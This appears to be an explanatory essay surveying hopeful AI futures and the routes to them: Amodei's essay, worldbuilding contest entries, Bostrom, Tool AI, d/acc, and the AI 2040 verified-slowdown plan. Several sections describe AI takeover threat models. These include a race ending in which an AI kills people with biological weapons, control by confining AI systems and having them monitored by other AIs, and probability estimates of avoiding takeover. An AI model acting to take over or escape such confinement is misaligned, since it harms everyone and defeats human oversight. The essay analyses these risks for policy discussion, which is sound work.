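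The team first wrote the ending they found most plausible, without aiming for a particular outcome. In this "race" ending, developers press on with an AI system that they have reason to distrust. The team then wrote a more hopeful "slowdown" branch, which went through several drafts. This time they chose the outcome in advance and asked what would most likely leave humans in control, starting from the same turning point, with an untrustworthy AI system and too much power in too few hands. The result is not a plan, because it starts from a situation that sensible people would have tried to avoid. The team thinks slowing down is a better choice than racing, but they reject many of the other decisions in both branches and do not offer the hopeful one as a roadmap.

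## What would life in a good future with AI be like?

The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* is mostly about how people keep control of AI. Other writers assume that people succeed in this and describe life afterwards.

### Dario Amodei's essay

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known recent description. It covers the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which Amodei defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. His main guess is that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into that period, and he applies the same reasoning to the mind.

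Amodei expects AI to speed up work on drugs, genetics, tools that measure and alter the activity of neurons, computer models of the brain, and behavioural help such as an AI coach. He guesses that this work would cure or prevent most mental illness within a century without AI, and so could do it within a decade with AI. That includes depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress disorder. He is less sure about conditions that reflect the brain's structure, such as psychopathy. He also expects treatments for bad tempers, drowsiness and everyday anxiety, and thinks people could spend much more of their lives in states such as creative inspiration or meditative peace.

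The argument's weak step is its assumption that unaided researchers would cure most mental illness in a hundred years. Nobody knows whether they would, so the estimate that research moving ten times faster would take ten years is also uncertain. Amodei used to build probes for studying small groups of neurons, but he says he is no expert on psychiatric disease. He also warns that embryo screening for illnesses with many genetic causes could accidentally select against good traits.

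He is less confident about poverty, because economies depend on human decisions and because corruption and weak institutions would slow any plan. He is most confident about the health goals. He thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, and suggests aiming for a developing world that is healthier than rich countries are today. Some diseases would need only a few central actions. For example, a single-dose malaria vaccine is much easier to distribute than repeated treatment, and wiping out the mosquitoes that carry malaria would remove the need to treat people individually.

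Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which developing countries have economic growth of 20% a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He cites as precedent several East Asian economies that sustained half that rate, about 10%, late in the twentieth century. He writes that 20% growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where output per person is about $2,000 a year, to China's present level in five to ten years. At that rate, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so reaching China's figure of around $13,000 would take about ten years, the far end of his range. Reaching the present American level of $75,000 would take about twenty years. If the 20% refers to total output rather than output per person, population growth would make all of this slower.

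Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, since it can help either side in a conflict and would improve propaganda and surveillance. He proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its own supply of advanced chips, keep them from its adversaries, and use AI to gain military superiority. It would offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support, until even its worst opponents would do better to stop competing. Within countries, he hopes that AI that dictators can't censor would help dissidents, that courts could use AI to reduce bias, and that an AI adviser could get people everything the law entitles them to. He calls these ideas somewhat vague and possibly "unrealistically utopian".

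Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente would harm American security, whatever one's ethical views. His main reason is that nobody knows how to control the systems such a race would produce, so the winner would lose control as well. Amodei's essay doesn't address this problem because it assumes the risks have already been dealt with. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes the earlier one as a dream of "a civilization that had made it through to adulthood" and says it is deeply unclear whether our political systems are mature enough for the power that is coming.

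Amodei says he writes only briefly about work and meaning because he lacks clear answers. He is fairly relaxed about meaning. He argues that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind, and says he can spend a day trying to cycle up a mountain faster without caring that somebody else is much better at it. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships.

He worries more about money. As long as AI does only 90% of a job, people can concentrate on the other 10% and may earn more. In the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that people can no longer earn a living this way. He mentions a large universal basic income, or an economy of AI systems that give resources to people according to some measure of what deserves reward. He suspects that nobody has yet imagined the right arrangement. The essay offers a growth target for developing countries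 but doesn't explain how an ordinary person would pay for groceries once AI can do every job.

### Three worlds from the 2022 contest

The Future of Life Institute's contest required more detail. Entrants had to write a history with dates and describe two days of life in 2045. The institute interviewed the winners for a podcast, *Imagine A World*, but said it did not endorse any of their ideas.

To Light, by Mako Yass, a programmer and philosopher in Auckland, won first prize. In the story, researchers learn to read an AI system's actual predictions and find that one system predicts human extinction within fifty years of its release. Alarmed governments form a worldwide alliance, which builds a safe AGI. Every person then receives an equal share of humanity's future resources and excellent financial advice. Yass told the Future of Life Institute that this might be enough to keep the world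 equal, but that nobody yet knows whether redistribution would have to continue.

Life in To Light is very strange by 2045. Drones shaped like doves deliver a living drug called Brightmoss, which prevents most diseases and greatly extends life. People can also have their minds moved into a stronger form, though Yass deliberately leaves the process vague. By 2037 the average user spends almost 90% of waking hours in virtual reality, through ordinary-looking glasses. Some people move to huge structures around the sun. Others refuse the drug and live in simpler communities closer to nature. Nobody forces them to take it, but Yass regards each refusal as a tragedy, and much of the story is about persuading them.

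Core Central, which shared second place, came from seven researchers at two Cambridge centres that study AI and catastrophic risk. Lara Mani, one of the seven, said that some of them had hardly ever tried to think optimistically about the future before. Their world has a single AGI. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), which uses the world's alternative title, Meraki, describes a central computer beneath Antarctica that directs largely independent regional "cores". Most people rarely notice the cores and deal instead with friendly "avatars" who work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats. A United Nations agency founded by an AI system employs people and avatars to check that the AGI takes many cultures' values into account.

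In the story, every government uses the system by 2043, and in 2045 the world is about to vote on becoming one state. People have less and less need to work, and many study or take up hobbies. The team intended inequality to fall but gave no clear mechanism for sharing income. Two members openly discussed the drawbacks with the Future of Life Institute. The system collects data on a large scale. People can opt out, but those who opt in may get more from it, and countries that stay outside fall behind their neighbours. One author was still unsure how to feel about that imbalance of power. Some people in the story campaign for their own local AI systems, and the team left their demand unresolved.

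Digital Nations, by a team of three in Kenya, shared third place. In this scenario, the most advanced AI systems are "digital persons", modelled on biological brains. People bring them up in nurseries, and those who grow up under too much control become stunted or even suicidal. Some digital persons go on to found nations without territory and try to persuade people to join. Tonga becomes the first digital nation after rising seas force most of its people to leave. In real life, nearby Tuvalu announced a similar plan less than a year after the institute announced the winners.

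Daily life in Digital Nations is the most familiar of the three. People still have fragile egos and quarrel, but they can keep up friendships across the world more easily and belong to several nations at once. African countries grow richer and malaria disappears, but inequality barely falls until digital persons suggest new ways to reduce it. Its authors told the Future of Life Institute that it was not a utopia.

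| Vision | Who controls AI | How people share wealth | What people do all day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | Companies working with a coalition of democracies | Undecided, perhaps partly a basic income | Friendships, games and difficult projects |
| To Light | A global alliance at first, then humans and AI together | An equal share of all future resources | Meet in virtual reality; some move into space |
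| Core Central | One world system, with a UN agency checking it | More equally, by no stated method | Study and hobbies, with little necessary work |
| Digital Nations | Digital persons act for themselves after a human upbringing | Unequally until late in the story | Ordinary life, with membership of several nations |

Other entrants were more cautious about using AGI. In Hall of Mirrors, another third-place world, people build AGI but keep it from affecting everyday life, while narrower AI improves medicine and therapy. According to the Future of Life Institute, inequality persists and society splits into media bubbles with irreconcilable views. In *FLI podcast series, "Imagine A World"*, the contestant Jackson Wagner summarised a world, created by two academics in Bristol, in which people consult large, heavily regulated AGI systems as they might an oracle. In that world, most manual jobs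 have gone, and countries act out their rivalries in a virtual war.

The contest got its best entrants to say who would be in charge, but it was less successful at getting them to explain how money would be shared. To Light is the only one of the three with a definite rule for this, and its author doesn't know whether the rule would last.

### Six short visions from the Foresight Institute

The people who attended the Foresight Institute's Existential Hope Day in February 2023 wrote six much shorter visions together. Beatrice Erkers reads them aloud in the institute's *Existential Hope Special* (2023), and Duettmann and Erkers include them in their account of the day.

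- *Epistemic Revolution*: AI helps people learn much faster and resolve conflicts better, with strong privacy and education for everyone.
- *Multigenerational Habitat in Space*: people live on Earth and in spacecraft with fish ponds, enjoy zero-gravity sports, and learn through practical experience instead of lectures.
- *AI-Enabled Personal Flourishing*: AI coaches study people's past choices and help them act on their deeper values.
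- *Good Singularity*: society has a basic income, protected wildlife and a "true truth system" that makes institutions accountable. After ten years there are fewer wars and Congress has higher approval ratings.
- *Flying Cows*: unlimited clean energy powers flying electric bicycles, on which healthy old people travel over the countryside among drones made to look like birds and animals.
- *Human-AI Partnership/Paretotopia*: AGI and clean energy bring abundance and long life, and AI mediates between communities whose members find meaning in the same things.

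These visions mostly describe a future without explaining how it came about. Two of them, Epistemic Revolution and Flying Cows, treat concentrated control of AI as a serious obstacle, but neither explains how people overcame it. Good Singularity gives a few dated signs of progress, more than the others do, but it doesn't say how its truth system would distinguish truth from error or who would run it. The group had only one day to design a civilisation, and the visions are more useful as evidence of what its members hope for than as explanations of how to get there.

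### Bostrom's solved world

*Deep Utopia* (2024), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, begins roughly where the other visions end. Bostrom supposes that technology has completely removed problems such as scarcity and illness, and considers what would then give people a purpose. Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Deep Utopia* explains that most older utopias were "shallow", meaning that they still had scarcity and illness, but their governments distributed goods fairly and everyone had good health care.

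Bostrom separates two ways in which people might become redundant. In shallow redundancy, there are no jobs left for them. He thinks people could adapt to this fairly well by learning to value leisure. Deep redundancy is worse, because even the efforts people make for their own benefit become unnecessary. In one example from *Deep Utopia*, tiny machines in the body could keep people fit without exercise. The *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) describes such a world as "post-instrumental", because AI could do almost anything better, including a person's own self-improvement.

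Amodei's example of cycling up a mountain illustrates the difference. The cyclist doesn't mind that somebody else is faster, so shallow redundancy is no threat. Suppose, though, that an injection gave the same strength as a year of training, and another treatment gave the satisfaction of having trained. The cyclist could still train, but would no longer need to train to get any of the results, including the feeling of reaching the top.

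Bostrom argues that pleasure and rich experience are good whether or not they lead to anything. He adds that people can do things for their own sake, such as dancing, or adopt artificial purposes, such as climbing a mountain without help, where being carried up by a machine would defeat the purpose. Culture and other people can supply further purposes. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* mentions honouring the traditions of one's elders, and a "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs something from one particular person.

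That last suggestion seems the most promising. If a woman asks her brother to sing at her wedding because she wants to hear him, a machine that sings better is no substitute. But if she invented the request to give him something to do, and he knows it, it seems to give him little purpose. Bostrom's world may depend on people continuing to want things from particular people, which abundance doesn't guarantee.

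Reviewers have also questioned the premise of a solved world. Calum Chace, who writes about AI, finds it implausible because every solved problem so far has revealed new ones. He prefers "protopia", the writer Kevin Kelly's word for a society that is very good and gets a little better each day. Arena Magazine complains that Bostrom keeps ordinary humans in charge of the universe and never considers how other beings would fare. That seems too strong, since Chace says the book is also about post-humans. Bayesian Investor's review *Deep Utopia* (2024) notes that Bostrom is fairly cautious about endorsing particular features of a utopia. This is probably wise, and the book is more useful for testing other people's utopias than as a design for one.

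### Where the visions agree and conflict

Most of these writers want much less disease and poverty, more time for friendship and learning, and AI that helps people live as they choose. It seems to Amodei as if many attempts to imagine a good world would "inevitably lead roughly here".

The writers do agree, but less so about institutions. Core Central depends on one AI system and large-scale data collection, while Flying Cows has a decentralised network and makes data privacy a priority. In To Light everyone gets equal wealth all at once, while in Digital Nations inequality is accepted for decades. Amodei leaves mind uploading out of the five to ten years he describes and avoids the tone of science fiction, because he thinks it makes a good future read like "a fantasy for a narrow subculture". The contest's judges, however, gave first prize to a world full of science-fiction ideas.

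They also struggle with how to treat people who refuse to take part. Amodei opposes coercing them but worries that people who refuse AI's benefits could become an underclass, which he calls the "opt-out problem". Yass accommodates them but hopes they will change their minds. Core Central lets individuals opt out of data collection but puts countries that stay outside at a disadvantage. All three treat refusal mainly as a problem for the good society to manage, and spend little time on the possibility that the people who refuse are right.

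### Why utopias put readers off

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggests three reasons why readers dislike most utopias. Descriptions tend to be dull because they leave out the conflicts that make a story interesting. They tend to be homogeneous because a short text can show only a few ways of living, and readers imagine everyone living like that. They are also alien, and a world very different from our own makes people uneasy even if its inhabitants are happy.

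Readers' distaste for a future is therefore poor evidence against it. A farmer from the year 1300 who heard about a modern office worker's day might well find it bleak, with so little prayer and so many hours in front of a screen. But the farmer might also be right about something. Karnofsky's explanation implies that even a good future would be hard to describe attractively, but it doesn't give us an easy way to tell which off-putting futures are actually bad.

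Writers have tried several ways to make good futures seem less strange or less dull. Protopia moves in small steps from the present, though enough small steps still lead somewhere strange. Core Central and Digital Nations deliberately keep political and religious disagreement. Yass put the drama among the people who refuse Brightmoss, but regretted not making clear that there are very few of them. Stories need trouble, but adding it gives readers a misleading idea of how much trouble there would be.

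Pluralist designs, which let people choose among many kinds of community, are the obvious answer to homogeneity. Digital Nations goes furthest, because its people can leave a nation without leaving home. Letting people choose works well when they disagree about religion or work, but less well for things everyone has to share, such as the climate, or whether anyone may build a dangerous AI system. Offering so many choices also makes the future harder to picture, because a list of two hundred communities doesn't show what it would be like to live in any of them.

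### Popper's case against blueprints

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 lecture, that utopias are dangerous. In his account, utopians think that a rational person chooses means to suit an end, so politics must first settle on an ideal society. But no scientific method can show which ideal is correct, so people with different ideals who can't persuade each other will be tempted to crush each other instead. Such a large project also takes decades, so its leaders have to stop people from changing their minds along the way. Popper recommends working against definite evils, such as poverty and disease, because people can agree on these far more easily than on an ideal.

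By this standard much of Amodei's essay does well, because people can want a malaria vaccine without having a theory of the perfect society. The entente does less well. Amodei wants democracies to gain enough military and economic power to set the terms on which AI arrives, and he hopes their advantage will last. He has good reasons to fear dictators with powerful AI, and preventing tyranny is the sort of aim Popper would accept. But a plan to isolate countries until they accept a particular political order comes close to what worried Popper. A blueprint for To Light or Core Central would also need the whole world to join a single project.

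One answer is to leave the question open for now. The philosopher William MacAskill uses "viatopia" for a state of society that can reach a very good future, whatever that future turns out to be. It would probably have a low risk of catastrophe, many surviving moral outlooks, and enough time for people to deliberate before making irreversible decisions. To Light includes a similar idea. In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner describes To Light's structures around the sun as the setting for a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity works out what it values before committing itself.

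Viatopia answers Popper's point about ends quite well, because a Buddhist and a libertarian can both want to avoid extinction and keep their options open. It also partly avoids Karnofsky's problem, since there is no finished society to describe. But it doesn't remove the need for coercion. Suppose one group wants to send self-copying probes to other stars while everyone else is still deliberating. The probes can't be recalled once launched, so somebody has to stop the group, even though it may have sincere reasons for going. Popper's question then applies to the rules of the waiting period, because somebody has to decide which choices are irreversible and how long everyone waits. Those rules are much easier to agree on than a whole way of life, so viatopia is an improvement on a blueprint, but it is still a political project that could be used to justify force.

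In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler argued that AI could make so much new wealth available that rival groups would do better to share it than to fight over it. The name "Paretotopia" comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off, and Drexler looks for futures that leave nearly every party much better off.

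An example with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Two blocs each own half of the world's wealth, and each values every doubling of its wealth equally. AI then multiplies total wealth by about 1,000. If the blocs keep equal shares, each gains ten doublings. A bloc that seized everything would gain eleven. If a failed attempt would leave it no richer than it is today, the gamble is worth taking only when the chance of success is above about 91%. If AI had increased total wealth by only 10%, a bloc would gain about a seventh of a doubling by sharing and just over one by seizing everything, so the gamble would be worth taking at any chance above about 12%.

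The argument is strong when growth is very large and the parties care about how much they have. It fails when they care about rank, because two countries can't both be the stronger one, even if both become a thousand times richer. A ruler who wants power over others may see no gain in abundance, and Core Central accepts that dictators would lose from the world it describes. Each side also has to trust the other to keep sharing after the other has the more powerful AI.

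Fairness is a further difficulty, because making everyone a thousand times richer wouldn't change the ratio between rich and poor. Yass's equal division would fix that, but anyone who now owns more than 1,000 times the average would lose by it, so some of the richest people would have a reason to resist. The Foresight Institute's vision of a "Pareto-optimal utopia where everyone benefits" blurs this issue. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A world in which one person owns everything can meet that condition, so Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee that everyone benefits.

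Drexler's idea reduces the incentive for violence but may not eliminate it. It helps most with rivals who want security and prosperity, and least with the rulers Amodei fears.

### Whose good future is it?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, argue that many of these visions belong to one narrow ideology. The acronym in the title of their paper, *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), stands for seven connected movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that the promise of an AI utopia helps a small, wealthy group to build AGI while others suffer the harms. They would prefer AI systems with a limited, well-defined purpose that engineers can test properly.

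The historical link to eugenics is the weaker part of the case. Whether preventing schizophrenia is good doesn't depend on who first proposed it, and none of the visions above includes forced sterilisation. The link matters most for embryo screening. Amodei would leave screening to parents' choice and expects it to be controversial. But if nearly everyone screened for a condition, people who still had it might find less support and patience.

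The criticism that these visions are narrow is harder to dismiss. Amodei compares his values with those of the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, and Core Central also cites these books as an inspiration. Yass and Wagner both drew on Ada Palmer's science fiction. If several attempts to imagine a good world arrive at similar places, as Amodei suggests, one reason may be that the writers have read the same books. Amodei grants that some people will disagree with political choices in his essay. One Core Central author thinks that optimism has a bad name in some circles because people associate it with "a certain kind of Silicon Valley libertarianism", and would like to see more varied visions.

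The usual remedy is to invite more people. The contest drew teams from around the world, which did make a difference. The Kenyan team wrote about drought, open borders within Africa and the loss of island homes, topics that get little space in To Light. The Bristol team emphasised listening to marginalised people. Another finalist imagined a government of citizens chosen by lot.

But all of these people chose to enter a contest whose rules assumed that AGI would be built. Someone who agreed with Gebru and Torres that nobody should build it could not submit the world they wanted. This kind of participation produces a wider range of visions, which answers the complaint that hopeful visions all look alike. It mostly fails to answer the complaint about power, because the organisers still set the question.

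A fuller version would let people reject the technology as well as fill in the details of a future that includes it, and would give their answers some influence over what companies build. Tools for consulting large numbers of people are starting to appear. Amodei mentions experiments, some involving Anthropic, in which AI helps citizens find common ground. The Foresight Institute's course imagines a 2035 in which AI is still a tool, which is closer to the limited systems that Gebru and Torres favour, but here too the organisers chose the premise.

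## By what routes could the world get there?

The worldbuilding course assumes that people still control AI in 2035. In the Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* (2025), Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers try to explain how that could happen, using two scenarios that also run to 2035. One, Tool AI, limits what AI systems may do on their own. The other, d/acc, spreads technology widely and puts defence first. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, published a third route, a plan for reaching superintelligence slowly under an agreement between the United States and China.

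Petrini and Erkers interviewed experts and put their drafts through several rounds of feedback. They chose these two futures because people often mention them but rarely work them out in detail. The Foresight Institute lists thirteen contributors to each scenario and notes that they don't necessarily endorse the result. The economist Anton Korinek, Owen Cotton-Barratt and researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped with Tool AI. The d/acc contributors include Christine Peterson and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and the best-known advocate of d/acc. Some contributors were already campaigning for the route they advised on, so the interviews probably revealed more about what supporters think each route needs than about who would block it.

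### Tool AI

The Tool AI scenario assumes that controllable, often narrow systems could deliver many of the benefits people hope to get from AGI. In a search for new antibiotics, for example, a tool might propose 500 molecules and explain its reasons, and chemists would decide which ones to make. An agent with the same knowledge of chemistry would pick the molecules itself, order the ingredients, run the laboratory and change the research plan when results came in. The agent would be faster, but with the tool it would be much easier to tell who decided what.

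Anthony Aguirre, one of the Tool AI contributors, has written the most explicit account of what such a world would choose not to build. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2025) proposes to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence by avoiding systems that are general, autonomous and highly capable all at once. He considers systems with only one of these properties fairly harmless, such as an auction-bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) or AlphaGo, the program that beats the best human Go players (highly capable). Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and would need a lot of work to manage. Aguirre doesn't claim that tools are safe, but he compares them to a chainsaw and a fully autonomous system to a pet tiger.

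In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (May 2026), Aguirre argues for legal liability, limits on access, outside guardrails and international cooperation. One country acting alone could introduce liability. The strictest form would make anyone who runs a system with all three properties pay for whatever harm it does, however careful they were, much as the law already treats people who use explosives. A cap on the computing power that goes into a single model is harder to introduce, because developers could move abroad. Somebody would also have to keep lowering the cap, since better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

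Choosing tools would probably mean slower economic growth. RAND modelled a "Tool World", in which AI only ever assists people, and an "Agent World", in which it can replace them completely. The economy grew faster in Agent World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. Even the median gap would make the economy almost 30% larger than in Tool World after ten years. RAND treats its results as an upper bound because they assume that the agents are safe and do what people want, which nobody has shown. If that assumption is wrong, it may be well worth giving up the extra growth to avoid the agents. But a country could hope to gain that growth by breaking rules against agents that everyone else follows.

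Petrini and Erkers asked what would happen if people chose to scale up tools instead of agents. By late 2026 the market has largely moved to agents, which companies sell widely. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, recalls that coding agents took over very quickly early in the year. A coding agent works alone, is highly capable, and is fairly general, because the model inside it can also draft a contract. That is close to the combination Aguirre wants to prevent. A government could have taken the tool route in 2025 by declining to allow something new, but now it would have to take away products that companies and voters use every day.

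A weaker version might still be possible, in which governments leave today's agents on sale, make developers liable for them, require a person to approve important actions, and ban anything much more capable. That would block the most capable systems in Aguirre's range. It might not preserve human judgement, though, because someone who approves 400 actions a day is hardly judging any of them. Tool AI therefore looks unlikely to describe the world in 2035, but it is still a reasonable argument about where to stop making AI more capable.

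### d/acc

The "acc" in d/acc stands for acceleration, and the "d" stands for decentralised, democratic, defensive and differential. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies relative to others, so that protection arrives before the danger. Buterin's list of what to build includes software that can be mathematically proved correct, cryptography, secure and open hardware, defences against pandemics, reliable food supplies, and better ways for the public to find out what is true.

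This route places very few legal restrictions on anyone, so it needs less agreement than Tool AI. A foundation can pay for research on air filters without asking a government, and a company can publish a secure chip design. But the order of events matters a great deal. Suppose a new AI model can find the flaws in a hospital's software in one day, and the hospital needs two months to fix them. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers have two months to do damage, but if hospitals get it three months early, they will have fixed the flaws before attackers can use it.

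The example also shows that the meanings of the "d" can conflict. Giving hospitals a head start is defensive but not very decentralised, because somebody has to decide who counts as a hospital and keep the model from everyone else in the meantime.

Critics worry most that the head start will be too short. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that rogue actors could cause a catastrophe more easily if AI systems skilled in hacking and virology spread widely. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* takes a more balanced view, saying that open-weight models encourage innovation and stop power from concentrating but require strong defences against misuse.

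Buterin addressed this kind of worry in his July 2025 response to *AI 2027*. In that scenario's "race" ending, an AI system becomes vastly more capable and wipes people out with biological weapons. Buterin objected that the scenario assumes everyone else's defences hardly improve in the meantime. He argued that if AI can cover the land with robot factories within a few years, other AI systems should by then have been able to fit buildings with air filters and pathogen sensors, and to repair most of the world's software.

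This is a good answer to a story in which one AI attacks a world whose defences haven't improved. It works best when the leading system is only slightly ahead, because the defenders then have nearly the same abilities as the attacker. It also depends on people installing the defences. AI might design an excellent air filter in an afternoon, but a school district still has to buy 10,000 of them, and it may not do so until after the first outbreak. Spreading AI widely helps to keep the leader's advantage small, but it also increases the number of possible attackers. The balance between these effects probably differs between fields, because a software patch can reach a billion devices overnight, while protection against a new virus has to be installed building by building.

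Buterin recommends d/acc without claiming that it is enough. In a July 2026 comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Buterin says he has no idea whether superintelligence is close or AI will turn out to be a normal technology. He supports d/acc because its projects are "clearly worth doing in both worlds". Mowshowitz, an AI blogger, agrees that the projects are good but thinks they wouldn't be enough if superintelligence arrived.

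Erkers discussed how to combine the two routes in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2025). The two fit together fairly well because Tool AI restricts the most dangerous systems and d/acc prepares people for the rest. Neither helps much if a company or government is determined to build superintelligence anyway.

### The deal in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project on 9 July 2026, starts from that situation. Thomas Larsen led the work, and the six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project. They call their proposal Plan A and describe it as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", though they do predict what would follow from the policies they recommend. In their scenario, without those policies, AI automates AI research in 2030 and superintelligence follows about a year later. In Axios' *First look* (2026),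 Larsen says he wants the step from automated research to superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so".

In the story, AI is the biggest issue of the 2028 American election. In 2029 the new president proposes an agreement to China, and China accepts. Its leaders are worried about unemployment, losing control of AI, and what the United States might do to them if it reached superintelligence first.

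The two governments don't trust each other, so they begin by counting specialised AI chips. Training advanced AI takes enormous numbers of these chips, which only a few factories make and which sit in data centres that are hard to hide. In *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is a standard Nvidia AI chip) declare them first. Within a year, inspectors have accounted for every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's computing power. About 1% of chip sales can't be traced, mostly because of smuggling and poor records. Satellite images help to locate half of those missing chips, and the governments offer money and an amnesty for the rest.

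Meanwhile, nobody is allowed to train a new model. Companies can keep running their existing models in data centres that each side has fitted with devices to detect training. The first batch of this equipment would cost less than $10 billion, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of Kokotajlo's interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. By the end of 2029, most of the world has joined.

Research starts again in 2030 under four principles. Developers slow down whenever they need more time to be confident about safety. They publish nearly everything about how they train their models, but keep customers' conversations private. This openness and the slower pace let dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Finally, everything should be reversible, so governments prefer progress from bigger data centres to progress from better algorithms, because they can switch off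 a data centre but can't undo the discovery of an algorithm.

The fourth principle leads to the strangest part of the plan, "mutually assured compute destruction". The world keeps accumulating chips while the agreement holds, so if it collapsed, the race would resume with ten or a hundred times as much computing power and be even faster and more dangerous than before. China therefore builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal broke down, the United States and Canada would move to take the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips there to stop the United States from getting them. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had proposed a related form of deterrence, in which states would disable a rival's AI project if it made a bid for dominance. The version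 in *AI 2040* is gentler, because both sides agree to it beforehand and the targets are machines.

Between 2030 and 2035, developers scale AI to the level of the best human experts in every field, and then stop. Safety then depends mostly on confining the systems, which run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. The confined systems work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want. Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, expects them to contribute tens of billions of researcher-years.

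By 2040 the regulators are satisfied. They give AI systems final authority over a few matters, such as whether anyone may launch nuclear weapons, while elected or appointed humans still run ordinary policy. The careful move to superintelligence begins, and after a while people could not shut the systems down even if they wanted to.

Alexander gives several reasons for not taking longer than a decade, even though the point of the deal is to avoid hurrying. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Somebody who had hidden 1.5% of the world's chips might build a dangerous system in a little over ten years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university laboratory can train a dangerous AI, inspectors won't be able to find every project. But Plan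 A allows the pause to continue if the confined experts haven't solved alignment by 2040.

### A slowdown with explosive growth

"We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, compared with around 3% in a normal year. World output grows about 200-fold over the 2030s, according to a footnote quoted by a reader under the AI Futures Project's announcement, which works out at about 70% a year.

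AI and robots do about a fifth of all work by value in 2032 and 85% in 2035. Hamamoto reports that the share of Americans with jobs falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038, while Rodriguez and Cox give 8% for 2036–37. The government charges companies for permits to run chips and robots, and shares most of the money among American adults as a "citizen's dividend". The dividend starts at $45,000 a year in 2032 and reaches about $1 million by 2035, in 2025 dollars. Manufactured goods are very cheap by then, but land isn't.

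The dividend at least answers the question Amodei left open, of what people would live on without wages. The numbers are shaky, though. On the day of the launch, Alexander gave the dividend as $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. The current figures still imply a 22-fold rise between 2032 and 2035. The countries in the deal limit growth to one doubling a year, so the whole economy could grow at most eightfold in that time, and the dividend's share of national income would have to nearly triple. That is possible if the money that used to go to wages goes to whoever owns the machines and the state taxes most of it, but companies would fight that tax.

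People outside the United States receive much smaller dividends, averaging $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. An American's payment rises from about 38 times theirs to about 110 times over the same period. The team calls this "a concession to political reality" and doesn't defend it as fair. The Kenyan contestants who wrote Digital Nations might have questioned such a large concession in a positive vision.

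Kokotajlo expects life to be wonderful in material terms but socially bewildering. He expects robots to put up new apartment buildings everywhere, and today's political parties and many ideologies to disappear. He also expects society to change more slowly than technology, because people would still think at their usual speed even if their AI assistants thought a hundred times faster.

### Plans B, C, D and S

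The scenario branches in 2029, and the team describes what would happen if the president chose differently. Under Plan B the United States sabotages China's AI programme and uses the extra time for safety work. Under Plan C the leading American developer gives up part of its lead to work on safety, perhaps with some help from domestic regulation. Plan D is to race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of resources on safety. Plan S stops the development of more capable AI indefinitely.

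Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimated how the first four would turn out if someone attempted them from early 2029. Five authors then gave odds that each would actually happen. The table uses the figures in Hamamoto.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
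| B: sabotage China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C: spend the lead, with regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: spend the lead, without regulation | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is sure that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. Even under Plan A, he gives a 30% chance that the world avoids an AI takeover but the future still isn't great, for example because a few people end up with all the power. By his estimates, a campaign that moved ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the chance of a great future by about three points.

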